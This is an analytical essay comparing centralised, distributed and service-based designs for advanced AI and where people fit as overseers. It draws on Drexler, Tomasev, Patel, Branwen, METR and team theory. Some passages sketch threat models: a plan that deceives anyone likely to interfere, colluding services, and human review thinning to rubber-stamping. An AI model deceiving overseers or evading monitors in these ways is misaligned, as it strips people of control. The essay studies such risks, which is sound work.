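# Distributed and centralised architectures for advanced AI, and the place of people in them

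## Three questions about how an AI system is organised

The architecture of an AI system is the arrangement of its decision-making parts: how many there are, which of them can exchange messages, and whether one of them directs the others. A system can be a single program that does all the work, many programs that exchange requests and results without a manager, or something in between. Most current examples use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond to text with more text. An *agent* here is such a model running in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, picks an action such as a web search or a calculation, reads the result, and picks again.

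*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sketches how four AI agents might produce a financial report on a company. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, sends a search agent to find market news and corporate filings. A document agent extracts key figures, such as revenue and net income, from the filings. A calculation agent, which can write and run code, works out the trends from those figures and the market news. The orchestrator then turns the results into a readable summary. None of the four could do the whole analysis alone. Nobody ran this illustration as an experiment, but it is simple enough to examine part by part.

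We can ask who decides, who knows what, and where a person could take part, and the answer to one question tells you little about the other two. The orchestrator, which splits up the job and writes the final text, makes most of the decisions. But the search agent decides which news stories to pass on, and the document agent decides which of several numbers in a filing counts as "revenue", and the orchestrator may never be told that there was a choice. The document agent has read the whole filing, while the orchestrator has received only a few figures. The sketch doesn't mention a person, but whoever asked for the report might have wanted to correct the plan, approve a payment for data, or just receive the result.

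### The parts and the links between them

A *component* is a part of a larger system that makes some decisions by itself. All four agents are components. The code interpreter that the calculation agent uses is not, because it runs whatever it receives. The *centre* is the component that assigns work to the others and combines their results. In language-model systems, engineers usually call it the orchestrator.

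Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

Here $A$ is the set of agents $\{a_1, \dots, a_n\}$, and $E$ is the environment they act in, which for the report consists of the web, the filings and the machine that runs the code. $C$ is the set of communication links. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy, the rules that determine how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule an agent, whether memory survives from one round of work to the next, and when the system stops.

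Each agent also keeps a history. If agent $i$ takes action $\alpha_{i,t}$ at step $t$ and observes $o_{i,t}$, its history becomes

$$h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t})$$

where $\oplus$ just means "add to the end". The model chooses its next action from this history. The text that a language model has before it when it acts is its *context*, and context has a maximum length. A history that outgrows the limit loses some of its contents.

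It is worth keeping $C$ and $\Omega$ apart. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what the agents do. An orchestrator that may only forward messages and one that may throw out an agent's answer can sit on exactly the same links. The two together give five standard architectures:

| Architecture | Who can exchange messages | Who directs the work | Model calls grow with |
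|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | Nobody; there is one agent | That agent | $k$ |
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to a collector | Nobody, once work has begun | $nk$ |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator | $rnk$ |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other | The agents jointly, by consensus | $dnk$ |
| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some agents with each other | The orchestrator, with some matters left to the agents | $rnk$, plus the exchanges between agents |

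Here $k$ is the maximum number of steps per agent, $n$ is the number of agents, $r$ is the number of orchestration rounds and $d$ is the number of debate rounds. These are rates of growth, so they leave out constants that matter a good deal to what a system costs to run.

In a single-agent system, one agent searches, reads, calculates and writes the report in turn. Kim and colleagues print a similar trace of a single agent on a financial task. The agent searches for merger news, then searches company filings, then spends five more turns looking at one thing after another without getting very far into any of them. The advantage of using one agent is that the wording of the filing is still in its history when it writes the last paragraph.

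The example barely fits the independent version, because the agents have no link between them and the document agent cannot read the filings that the search agent found. Each agent would have to attempt the whole report, or a piece that needs nothing from the others, and a collector would gather the results. In the version that Kim and colleagues define, the collector only joins the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote, so if two agents arrive at different figures for net income, both go into the report.

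The centralised version is close to the original sketch. The orchestrator takes the filings from the search agent, hands them to the document agent, takes the figures back and hands those to the calculation agent. It can check each result on the way, but everything has to wait for it. The trace that Kim and colleagues give for this architecture divides the job by subject. One agent takes regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations, and the three can work at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues divide the job by skill, so each agent waits for the one before it. The links are again the same, but the policy is different, and the running time is probably very different too.

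Without the orchestrator, the system is decentralised, and the three specialists talk to each other directly. The calculation agent can ask the document agent whether last year's revenue is a restated figure. The agents exchange views in rounds until they agree, and no single agent decides what the report will claim. In the hybrid version, the orchestrator still assigns the work, but the agents can also put such questions to each other directly. Tomašev and colleagues have the calculation agent "receive" the figures without specifying the sender, so their sketch fits either the centralised or the hybrid pattern. Which arrangement performs best depends heavily on the task, as the experiments by Kim and colleagues, discussed later, show.

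### Three meanings of "distributed"

People call a system distributed when its computation runs on many machines, when many components make its decisions, or when many parties own its parts. These are different properties, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about distributed AI.

A single large model that runs on thousands of chips in several buildings is still one agent with one history. Conversely, all the agents in the report example could run on one rented server. They might even be instances of a single underlying model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes.

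Ownership is the easiest sense to overlook. Say a bank runs the orchestrator and buys search from one company and document reading from another. The orchestrator still directs everything, so decisions are as centralised as before, but three parties now own the system. If the search company changes its agent overnight, the bank may not find out until the reports look odd. Conversely, one firm could own a dozen agents that bargain among themselves as equals. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also point out that the agents in one system may come from different developers, and want developers to have a standard way to tell each other how their agents behave.

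The difference affects safety. An owner who built all the parts can try to put safeguards into them before switching the system on. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about "patchwork AGI", general ability that arises from many agents working together although none has it alone, partly because it could appear across a network that no single party designed. They also note that when a result has many contributors, it is hard to say which of them is accountable for it.

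### Access upward and downward

*Upward access* means that the centre can obtain a component's information, and *downward access* means that a component can obtain the centre's. A single agent automatically has the equivalent of both because every step of its work draws on the same history, at least until that history no longer fits in the context. Multiple agents have to compress their information into messages, and Kim and colleagues stress that this compression loses information.

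Either kind of access can exist without the other. Suppose access runs only upward, so that the orchestrator can read every agent's full log but sends each agent only a one-line order. The client has told the orchestrator that she is worried about a lawsuit. It orders the document agent only to extract revenue and net income, so the agent skips the footnote on legal costs. The orchestrator could still find the footnote in the log if it looked.

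Suppose now that access runs only downward, so every agent sees the client's whole letter and all of the orchestrator's notes but can return only a table of numbers. The document agent finds that the company changed its accounting rules between two of the years, but the table has no column for that. The calculation agent then fits a trend through figures that aren't comparable, and the orchestrator has no way to discover the mistake, although it has the authority to correct it.

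So having authority does not guarantee having knowledge. Ownership can also limit knowledge, since the company that sells the search agent may well keep its logs private. Even access to information does not guarantee its use. An agent with the client's letter in its context may still write as if the letter weren't there, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

These arrangements are older than language models. In 1962 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, held that a problem solver should be "a single personality" with a single context that it carries everywhere. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes this as the conventional view of its day. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, was organised differently. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*,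 describe a set of independent programs called knowledge sources, one turning sound segments into syllables, another turning syllables into words, and so on. The programs did not call each other but worked through a shared database, the "blackboard", where any of them could post or alter a hypothesis, and a change could trigger another program. This was close to full access in every direction. Even so, one scheduler ranked the waiting actions and ran whichever scored highest, and the system ran on a single time-shared computer. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly. Marvin Minsky applied a similar idea to the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which grew out of discussions with Seymour Papert at MIT and, as Singh recounts, their trouble with a block-building robot for which no one method was enough. Minsky's *Prologue* proposes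 a mind made of small agents, "each mindless by itself". In *Hierarchies*, an agent called Builder makes towers by switching on other agents, including Add, which in turn gives orders to Find, so Add is both a subordinate and a boss. Minsky writes in *The World of Blocks* that Builder contains no knowledge, only switches. It is a centre with authority and almost no upward access. Minsky thought the brain as a whole was like this too, and Closer To Truth's *Minsky’s Society of Mind* quotes him as saying that "there's no place that knows everything".

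### Where a person can stand

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement, and they sort systems by which of five roles is left to the user. Their running example is also a report, on the economic effects of generative AI, so the roles apply to the financial report with little change.

An *operator* plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a filing on request, and the person does roughly what the orchestrator did in the original sketch. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. She edits the plan, leaves the reading to the agent, does the data analysis herself, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. A *consultant* has less control. The agent leads and asks for her expertise and preferences, such as which line of business deserves a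 closer look. She can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control directly.

The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot get past something alone, such as a login screen, or when it needs approval for a consequential step. The difference between a consultant and an approver is smaller than it sounds. The agent asks a consultant what the report should contain, whereas it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already proposed. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

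In this literature, the word "consultant" can refer to either the AI or the human. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which "AI as a consultant" is a fairly low level, where the AI helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the human is the consultant and the agent leads. Scales of automation date back to work on remotely operated undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for their own use. The framework adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises.

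Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has high autonomy. This definition seems right, but it makes autonomy awkward to measure. They propose running an agent first with no help, then with approvals, then with advice and so on, until it passes some threshold of success, and assigning its autonomy level based on the help it needed. That works only if an agent designed to consult stops when nobody answers. If it finishes anyway, the test will rate it as fully autonomous, which may be more useful to know than what its developers intended.

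The roles also apply inside a system, because a "user" in this framework is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. The orchestrator, for example, is the search agent's user. Feng and colleagues observe that a system made entirely of agents that need an operator would wait for instructions, while one made entirely of agents that need only an observer might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. A person's role towards the orchestrator therefore doesn't determine her role towards the other agents. The client may approve the orchestrator's plan but have no contact with the agent that picks the revenue figure. An approver can have authority with hardly any access to what the agents know, while an observer with good logs can have plenty of access but no authority except the off-switch.

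The scale leaves out a sixth position, called a *contractor* here. Tomašev and colleagues consider agent collectives that set their own objectives and give people narrow jobs that need a specialist or a physical body. The report's orchestrator might pay an accountant to judge whether a particular lease counts as debt. It might also pay somebody to drive to a warehouse and count the stock, and that person may never learn that the report exists. The system requests the task and the person carries it out, so the contractor is not simply one step beyond observer. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a collective as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", even with humans supplying some of its abilities. They care about how broad the person's role is and how much say it carries.

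## Forecasts of many services, one central mind or an unplanned network

Forecasts of advanced AI differ on what its parts would be and how they would fit together. It could consist of many services, each with a limited task. It could be a company in which one central AI directs millions of copies of itself. General ability could also emerge in a network that nobody planned. Another view is that superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of any person, has existed for thousands of years in the form of organisations.

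Of these, only the organisations exist so far, so the others cannot yet be measured. We can still examine what each forecast assumes, where authority and knowledge would lie under it, and how well it withstands criticism.

### Services in place of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its forecast on what AI developers were already making. They built separate systems for tasks such as translating text and recognising images, and sold each as a service. If developers continue until services cover nearly every task, the collection has general intelligence even if no single service does. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). At the time, most people who worried about superintelligence pictured one rational agent pursuing a goal across the whole future of the world.

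A service performs a bounded task, which starts with a request, uses limited time and computation, and ends with a result. Drexler's main example is translation. Training on psychology, history and geophysics would make a translator better, perhaps until it knew more about the world than any person. But its developers would optimise it only for good, cheap translations, so it would use all that knowledge only to translate the next page. He concludes that superhuman knowledge needn't lead to strategic behaviour.

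That leaves the question of where new services come from. In the older scenarios, an AI rewrites its own program, gets better at rewriting it, and leaves its makers behind. Drexler replaces this with a short deduction:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate every human task, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate all of AI research, bit by bit.

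The deduction is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler labels a hypothesis. The premise doesn't specify the order or speed of events, and he counts this as a strength. In 2019 he could point to programs that searched for better neural-network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the search space. In this loop, AI research speeds up without any system modifying itself, because one set of systems designs, tests and releases another.

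CAIS includes agents as products. A customer who needs a bridge inspected every week for a year might order an agent to do it. The agent has no role in advancing AI research, and Drexler sees no reason to give it the tools to redesign itself.

Drexler leaves the choice of goals to clients and users. Some services coordinate others, so a single job may have a central coordinator, as the financial report did, but the collection as a whole has none. Developers can pool the experience of every deployed copy, as makers of self-driving cars can with millions of miles of driving a day. Each component needs to receive much less information, and Drexler regards limiting what it receives as a way to control it. People can guide and monitor basic research, such as the search for better algorithms, from outside its fast inner loop, more or less as consultants or observers. Applications that act on the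 world need closer management.

### Open agency

After large language models arrived, Drexler proposed a more specific design that he calls "open agency". For example, a health ministry might want a drug for a neglected disease. Officials write the goal as a prompt, with a budget and perhaps an outline of an acceptable plan. Several generative models draft plans, most of which are discarded. Other models, independent of the planners, compare the drafts and look for flaws to help the officials choose. Agents with narrow assignments then carry out the first steps, each within a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors check the results so that the ministry can revise the plan.

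The officials therefore still choose the goal, choose between plans, decide whether to change course and direct the development of the models. On the scale of human positions from the previous section, their role falls somewhere between consultant and approver. Drexler thinks the design suits jobs that take many skills and a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts a single agent for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come quickly and one person could do the job.

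One component writes the plan and another carries it out, so both must be able to read it. People can often read it too, and Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. This lets the officials see the plan, but not necessarily the reasons behind it. For example, a line about licensing a compound from a particular laboratory could look harmless even if it had a harmful purpose.

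Drexler also insists that he is dividing up roles, and that a large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of them. Open agency therefore divides authority among roles but may leave competence concentrated in one model, a noticeable shift from the translation services of 2019. If the same model writes and criticises the plans, the same blind spots will affect both tasks.

One objection is that splitting an AI into services either loses whatever made it intelligent or leaves one service so capable that it poses the whole safety problem by itself. In an online discussion of this objection, Drexler replied that more actors make collusion harder, and that deliberate differences between AIs can almost guarantee that they fail to conspire. He is relying on the other components to catch a dangerous one, so the components must really differ. Tomašev and colleagues count the similarity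 between copies of one model as an advantage, but it is a weakness for Drexler's purposes.

### Why agents might win anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen makes an influential case against limiting AI to advice in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI work like Google Maps. Such a "tool AI" calculates the best action and displays it, and a person decides whether to take it, whereas an agent AI takes the action itself.

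Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about processes in which only some steps get faster. If people account for a share $h$ of the time that a decision takes, and the machine's share becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program only doubles the speed. People can also become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the person picked one. From around 2007, Branwen writes, victories increasingly came from mistakes by the human players, some as trivial as a misclick.

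His other argument is that agents learn better, because they can decide which data to study and how long to think about a hard case. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also offers a proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can always choose to only answer, and that it does better wherever acting helps. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is.

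Much of this argument does not apply to Drexler's CAIS, which includes agents. Branwen describes Drexler's thesis as saying that narrow tools will win economically, which leaves out the agents that developers make to order. Most of Branwen's examples of useful agency are also small, bounded choices within a training process, such as which images to learn from or which network design to try. Both men cite programs that design neural networks as evidence for their own side.

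As machines get faster, human review takes up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a drug takes 1,000 days to develop, and people spend 10 of them, or 1 per cent, reviewing plans and results. If machines then do everything else a hundred times faster, the other 990 days shrink to about 10, and review takes up half the project. The pressure to cut review therefore grows as machines improve. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human advice will often be worth seeking. That seems right for a drug whose clinical trials take years however fast the machines are, but it is much less convincing for trading or defence against cyberattacks.

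The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Drexler's report in a piece also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He says the report's core idea is to look at how people will develop general intelligence. Shah accepts that services will probably come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody can build one. In vision and language, networks that learned the whole task from input to output had already overtaken systems that engineers built from separate stages.

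The objection is stronger if it allows for scale. With enough data and computation, a single network beats an assembly of parts at a given task, and harder tasks need more of both. As data and computation grow, single networks take over jobs that used to need an assembly, while engineers build new assemblies for jobs that single networks cannot yet do. Assemblies would then always do the hardest work of the day, but a single network would eventually replace each one. Language models fit this pattern fairly well, since one model now translates, summarises and writes code. Drexler can accommodate this by letting one model fill many roles, but he can then no longer rely on narrow components to keep a system safe.

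People could also combine services into a dangerous agent. Suppose one service writes long-range plans and another executes any plan it receives. Someone in a hurry could connect the two to the internet, ask for a cure for cancer and never read the plan. Limiting the planner to an hour of computing time would not limit what the plan does, which could include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Drexler lists dangerous agents and malicious users among the risks of CAIS, and he answers that AI security services could keep even very intelligent agents in check. Those services would have to be ready before the agents appear, and there may not be much time if making a dangerous agent takes only two services and a connection.

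### The automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel assumes that AIs can do basically anything a person can, and asks what a company would be like if AIs filled every job, including management. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and is 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how these firms will work. His running example is Google, with an AI replacing its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

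The firm starts by copying its best people, or their AI equivalents. If training one costs $T$ and running a copy costs $c$, then each of $n$ copies costs

$$\frac{T}{n} + c$$

so with a million copies, even a billion dollars of training adds only a thousand dollars to each. The firm can therefore afford a very deep education for all of them. It can also copy whole teams that are known to work well together. Patel's boldest use of copying is in management, where copies of the chief executive replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the code.

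A new copy of a central AI starts with everything the original knows, including the judgement that a human manager can't write down. After that, the two have different experiences, so the copy needs a message or an update to know what the centre learns later. Copying alone also doesn't give the centre what the copy learns.

Patel also expects copying to remove the principal-agent problem, which arises when employees pursue their own ends or can't tell what matters to the firm. This follows only if copies keep the same aims when they have different jobs. Two identical copies could still get in each other's way if one had orders to get the chip division more money and the other had orders to cut spending.

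Merging is supposed to give the central AI access to what is known lower in the firm. This AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", constantly sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they have learned. The copies might send it written summaries or pass on their internal states directly, or engineers might edit the network to insert a particular insight. Patel predicts almost no miscommunication within the firm. In a footnote, though, he considers whether the AIs should keep communicating in discrete symbols, since a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful. If they did, the central AI would again be working from summaries, though these might be very good.

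His precedents for merging don't show that one mind could combine what a salesman, a lawyer and a chip designer have learned, as the firm would need it to do every day. Tesla trains its driving software on the records of many drivers, which shows that a centre can learn from a large fleet when every vehicle does the same kind of job. In speculative decoding, which he also cites, a small model guesses the next words and a larger one checks them. This saves computation, but the large model learns nothing from the small one.

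Distillation, in which developers train a smaller or more specialised model from a larger one, makes the specialists affordable. Patel expects them to differ in skill and tacit knowledge but to share most facts, because facts take up little room. He observes that Llama-7B, a small language model by current standards, already stores more knowledge about both physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. A distilled data-centre operator would therefore have good access to the centre's general knowledge but less of its judgement, which is hard to fit in a small model. Whatever the operator learned on the job would reach the centre only through merging.

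Authority in this firm is about as centralised as it could be, and everything follows from one vision. Computing power goes to the most valuable decisions, and Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year just to run the central AI.

The economist Ronald Coase explained the existence of firms by the cost of doing business on the open market. Patel reasons that cheaper communication inside firms will make them much larger, but he doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the economy. Following Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success. Profit and loss are slow to arrive, but a firm can't make a profit just by convincing itself that a product is good. Customers still have to buy the product, even if it did well in a thousand of the central AI's simulations.

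This check weakens as the firm grows. A company that makes its own chips and generates its own power no longer sees a market price for either, and one with no serious rivals can stay profitable through years of bad decisions. The central AI would then lack the prices that, according to Friedrich Hayek, bring together knowledge dispersed among many people. Patel warns that an oversized firm's plans can diverge from the market, but he also accepts that better AI may favour larger firms, so it isn't clear how much correction would remain.

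In discussing control of the firm, he mentions only its owners. The AIs inside "suddenly know everything", while the shareholders know "roughly nothing", as he thinks they do today. So the principal-agent problem he removed from inside the firm returns, in a worse form, between the firm and its shareholders, who have formal authority over all of it but almost no access to what it knows. They have fewer tools than the observer described earlier, who has activity logs and an off-switch. Shareholders can vote or sell, but it's hard to do either sensibly when the AIs have put millions of hours of thought into their strategy.

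Patel's automated firm has one mind inside it but still has competitors, customers and courts outside. This makes it different from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, though the two can look alike. A singleton could be one machine or a world government with millions of staff, because Bostrom's definition concerns only the highest level of decision-making in the world. If the firm lost all its competitors, customers and outside courts, it would become a singleton, and it would also lose the outside measure of success that Patel relies on to correct it.

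### A network that nobody planned

The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe does not need such a centre. They start from the unevenness of current models, which can reason at PhD level on hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. The software around a model adds to the differences between agents. For example, an agent built for legal work has instructions and tools that make it better at law and may make it worse at everything else. If enough agents have complementary strengths, and each can pass a task to another that does it better, the network as a whole could be generally capable.

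Cost gives people a reason to use such a network. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose something cheaper and good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may still be slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a long way. How much that slight difference is worth depends on the cost of finding the right specialist and checking its work. Say that a specialist costs $c_s$ per task and succeeds with probability $p$, that routing and checking cost $r$, and that failed tasks go to a frontier model that costs $c_f$ and always succeeds. Trying the specialist first is cheaper on average when

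$$c_s + r < p\,c_f$$

Suppose a frontier model costs 100 cents per task, while a specialist costs 10 cents and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Trying the specialist first and sending its failures to the frontier model saves money if routing and checking cost less than 70 cents per task. If the frontier price drops to 15 cents, they must cost less than 2 cents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the economic argument for specialists depends more on cheap routing and checking as frontier models get cheaper.

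This is why Tomašev and colleagues suggest that common protocols may matter as much as the agents' skills. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, is a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers exchange requests. Adoption could still be slow. When firms took up electricity and information technology, they had to reorganise first, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. The network will be sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

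General ability might accumulate gradually, or it might arrive suddenly when somebody introduces an orchestrator that makes better use of existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues think it could also emerge without a central orchestrator, if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. Its emergence could go unnoticed because standard tests examine one system at a time. The researchers therefore propose watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

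No one decides for the whole network. Some agents may form a group with common goals, much as people form a corporation, while others only trade with each other, and prices combine their separate choices. Tomašev and colleagues point out that software can communicate very fast, and that a coordinating agent could deal with every participant directly, without layers of managers. That agent and the members of its group could then reach each other easily. Separate groups may share little more than a price and the finished work, and the owners may want to keep it that way.

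They describe two different futures for people. In one, a mature agent economy, the main human job is orchestration and verification, which means choosing what the network works on and checking what comes back. In the other, networks set their own objectives and hire people as contractors. They don't say which is more likely. Branwen's point about speed applies to verification as much as to any other human step, because a person who has to check a thousand results an hour will end up approving nearly all of them.

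#### The three-hour limit

Tomašev and colleagues argue that models are patchy, claiming that most have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

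The strongest models now have time horizons of more than three hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (March 2026) then corrected the values for recent models downwards by up to 20 per cent. The full 20 per cent would put GPT-5 just under three hours and Opus 4.5 a little over four. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, could only give a lower bound of 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In the January table, horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

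Single models are therefore no longer limited to three-hour tasks, although most may still be if one counts the small and cheap ones. Those models matter because a patchwork would use them for routine work. A model also fails about half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, so a company that needs a task done reliably might well want a second agent to check the first.

METR's figures provide much less evidence about patchiness. They come mainly from software tasks, so a model could have a horizon of several days and still be bad at reading a floor plan or judging a negotiation. The figures do weaken the idea that long tasks have to be split among agents because no single agent can complete them. If horizons keep lengthening, the case for a patchwork will rest more on price and on access, since even the best model can't use a database without the owner's permission. Tomašev and colleagues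 would also want safeguards for networks in which each member is already an AGI, so their safety concern doesn't depend on models being weak.

### Organisations with people in them

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence already exists. He told an audience at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are superintelligent because they can do things that no individual can, according to the university's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He sees AI as another way to map and extend the relationships between people. In his view, engineers who separate AI from people make it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that keeps a system stable, and less useful, because it has no place in the work that people do.

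Weyl's example of good organisation is Kaizen, the continuous-improvement method Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers on the line received selected information about the whole production process and their part in it, which they used to improve their own step. Weyl says managers have to bet on which information matters most, because a factory can't teach every worker everything about making a car. They deliberately pass down a small amount of information and leave decisions to people near the work. Patel's central AI, by contrast, reviews every detail itself.

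Weyl also discusses common knowledge, which the distinction between upward and downward access doesn't capture. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can act on it only after a child laughs out loud. Similarly, ten AI agents might each have read that a supplier is bankrupt, yet each might keep planning around what it expects the others to order. Weyl's talk included a tool for building common knowledge among people called Polis, which Taiwan's government has used. It shows users how posts fall into clusters of opinion and what the clusters have in common.

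In Weyl's account, people hold every sort of position, and who decides depends on the organisation. A democracy and a car company are both superintelligent by his definition, though their members have very different amounts of say. This breadth weakens it as a forecast. If any effective organisation counts, the definition doesn't distinguish a town council from a system that could outthink every government on Earth, which is what people worried about AI have in mind. Weyl responds by defining intelligence less by whether a system completes a task as a person would than by whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information.

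That may be a good test of an organisation, but it doesn't show whether organisations will keep people once AI can do their work for less. Patel and Weyl both start from the corporation. Patel sees its people as slow to train, impossible to copy and unable to share everything they know, while Weyl sees them as the source of the feedback the corporation needs to keep working. Neither has evidence that settles whether an automated firm with no people in it could get that feedback from its customers and accounts.

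### Coherence and likelihood

Drexler showed that, contrary to a common assumption, runaway improvement in AI does not require an agent that rewrites itself. One consistent alternative was enough to establish this, but showing that the alternative is likely takes much more. His deduction would hold equally well if automated research took five years or five hundred, and it does not cover what else people might build in the meantime.

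A more detailed forecast is easier to examine but less likely to come true as a whole. Patel gives the only probability among these forecasts, 25 per cent, and he doesn't break it down. If the firm he predicts depended on three independent developments, say cheap copying, successful merging and markets that still discipline the firm, each would need a probability of about 63 per cent for the total to reach 25. Anybody who thinks merging is unlikely would put the whole forecast well below 25 per cent.

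The forecasts overlap, so the remaining 75 per cent doesn't belong to the others either. Tomašev and colleagues name fully automated firms among the groups that could make up their network. Such a firm could buy CAIS-style services from outside, while other firms in the same economy might still be staffed mostly by people. All four descriptions could therefore be partly right in the same decade.

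Researchers can test some of the premises separately. METR's measurements made the three-hour claim out of date within months, and experiments can test whether a central system absorbs what its components learn. Drexler's claim that a system of rational agents need not behave like a single agent with a single goal is partly mathematical, so researchers can test it before any such system is built.

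## Formal theory of many parts acting as one agent

Drexler's claim that a system of rational agents need not behave like a single agent is part of a larger body of theory. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how much a group loses when its members each know something different, and under what conditions a group itself counts as an agent.

### Two coins and a centre

Two components, A and B, each see one flip of a fair coin, and neither sees the other's flip. Each must announce whether the two flips differ, and they succeed only if both are right.

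Without messages, A and B can succeed at most half the time. Whatever A sees, B's flip is equally likely to match it or not, so A is right with probability one half under any rule, and the pair can't succeed more often than A is right. They can reach one half by agreeing beforehand to always announce "different".

If both components report their flips to a centre, the centre knows the answer. But if it can't reply, the components learn nothing new and still succeed half the time. If the centre sends both of them one bit, 1 for "different" and 0 for "the same", they always succeed. If it sends the bit only to A, B still has to guess and the success rate falls back to one half. Upward access therefore doesn't help here until the centre can answer both components. If the centre could make the announcement itself, upward access alone would be enough. A and B could also succeed without a centre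 by telling each other what they saw.

Suppose instead that each component only has to announce its own flip. The components now succeed every time without any messages, and the centre adds nothing. Each component observes the same thing as before, but A's correct announcement no longer depends on B's flip. The value of downward access depends on how the parts' decisions interact, so nobody can work it out from a diagram of the links.

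If each coin in the original game lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the flips match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and the best rule without messages is for both components always to announce "the same". The centre's bit then adds 18 percentage points to the team's chance of success, instead of 50. Without the bit, A should announce "the same" even when it sees tails and can be 90 per cent sure that the flips differ. If B saw heads, B's announcement will be wrong and the team will fail whatever A does. A's announcement matters only if B also saw tails, and then "the same" is correct. A component that always announces its own best guess can therefore make the team slightly less likely to succeed.

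### Teams with one goal

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a general theory of such problems, called team theory. Let $\theta$ be the true state of the world. Member $i$ observes $y_i$, which depends on $\theta$, and follows a rule $\alpha_i$ that turns the observation into a decision. The team chooses all the rules in advance to maximise

$$E\big[u(\alpha_1(y_1), \dots, \alpha_n(y_n), \theta)\big]$$

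where $u$ is the value of the outcome to the whole team. In the coin game, $\theta$ is the pair of flips, and $u$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A new communication link changes what the members observe. Its value is the resulting increase in the best expected outcome, and the team should pay for it only if it costs less than that. With fair coins, the centre's bit is worth half a success.

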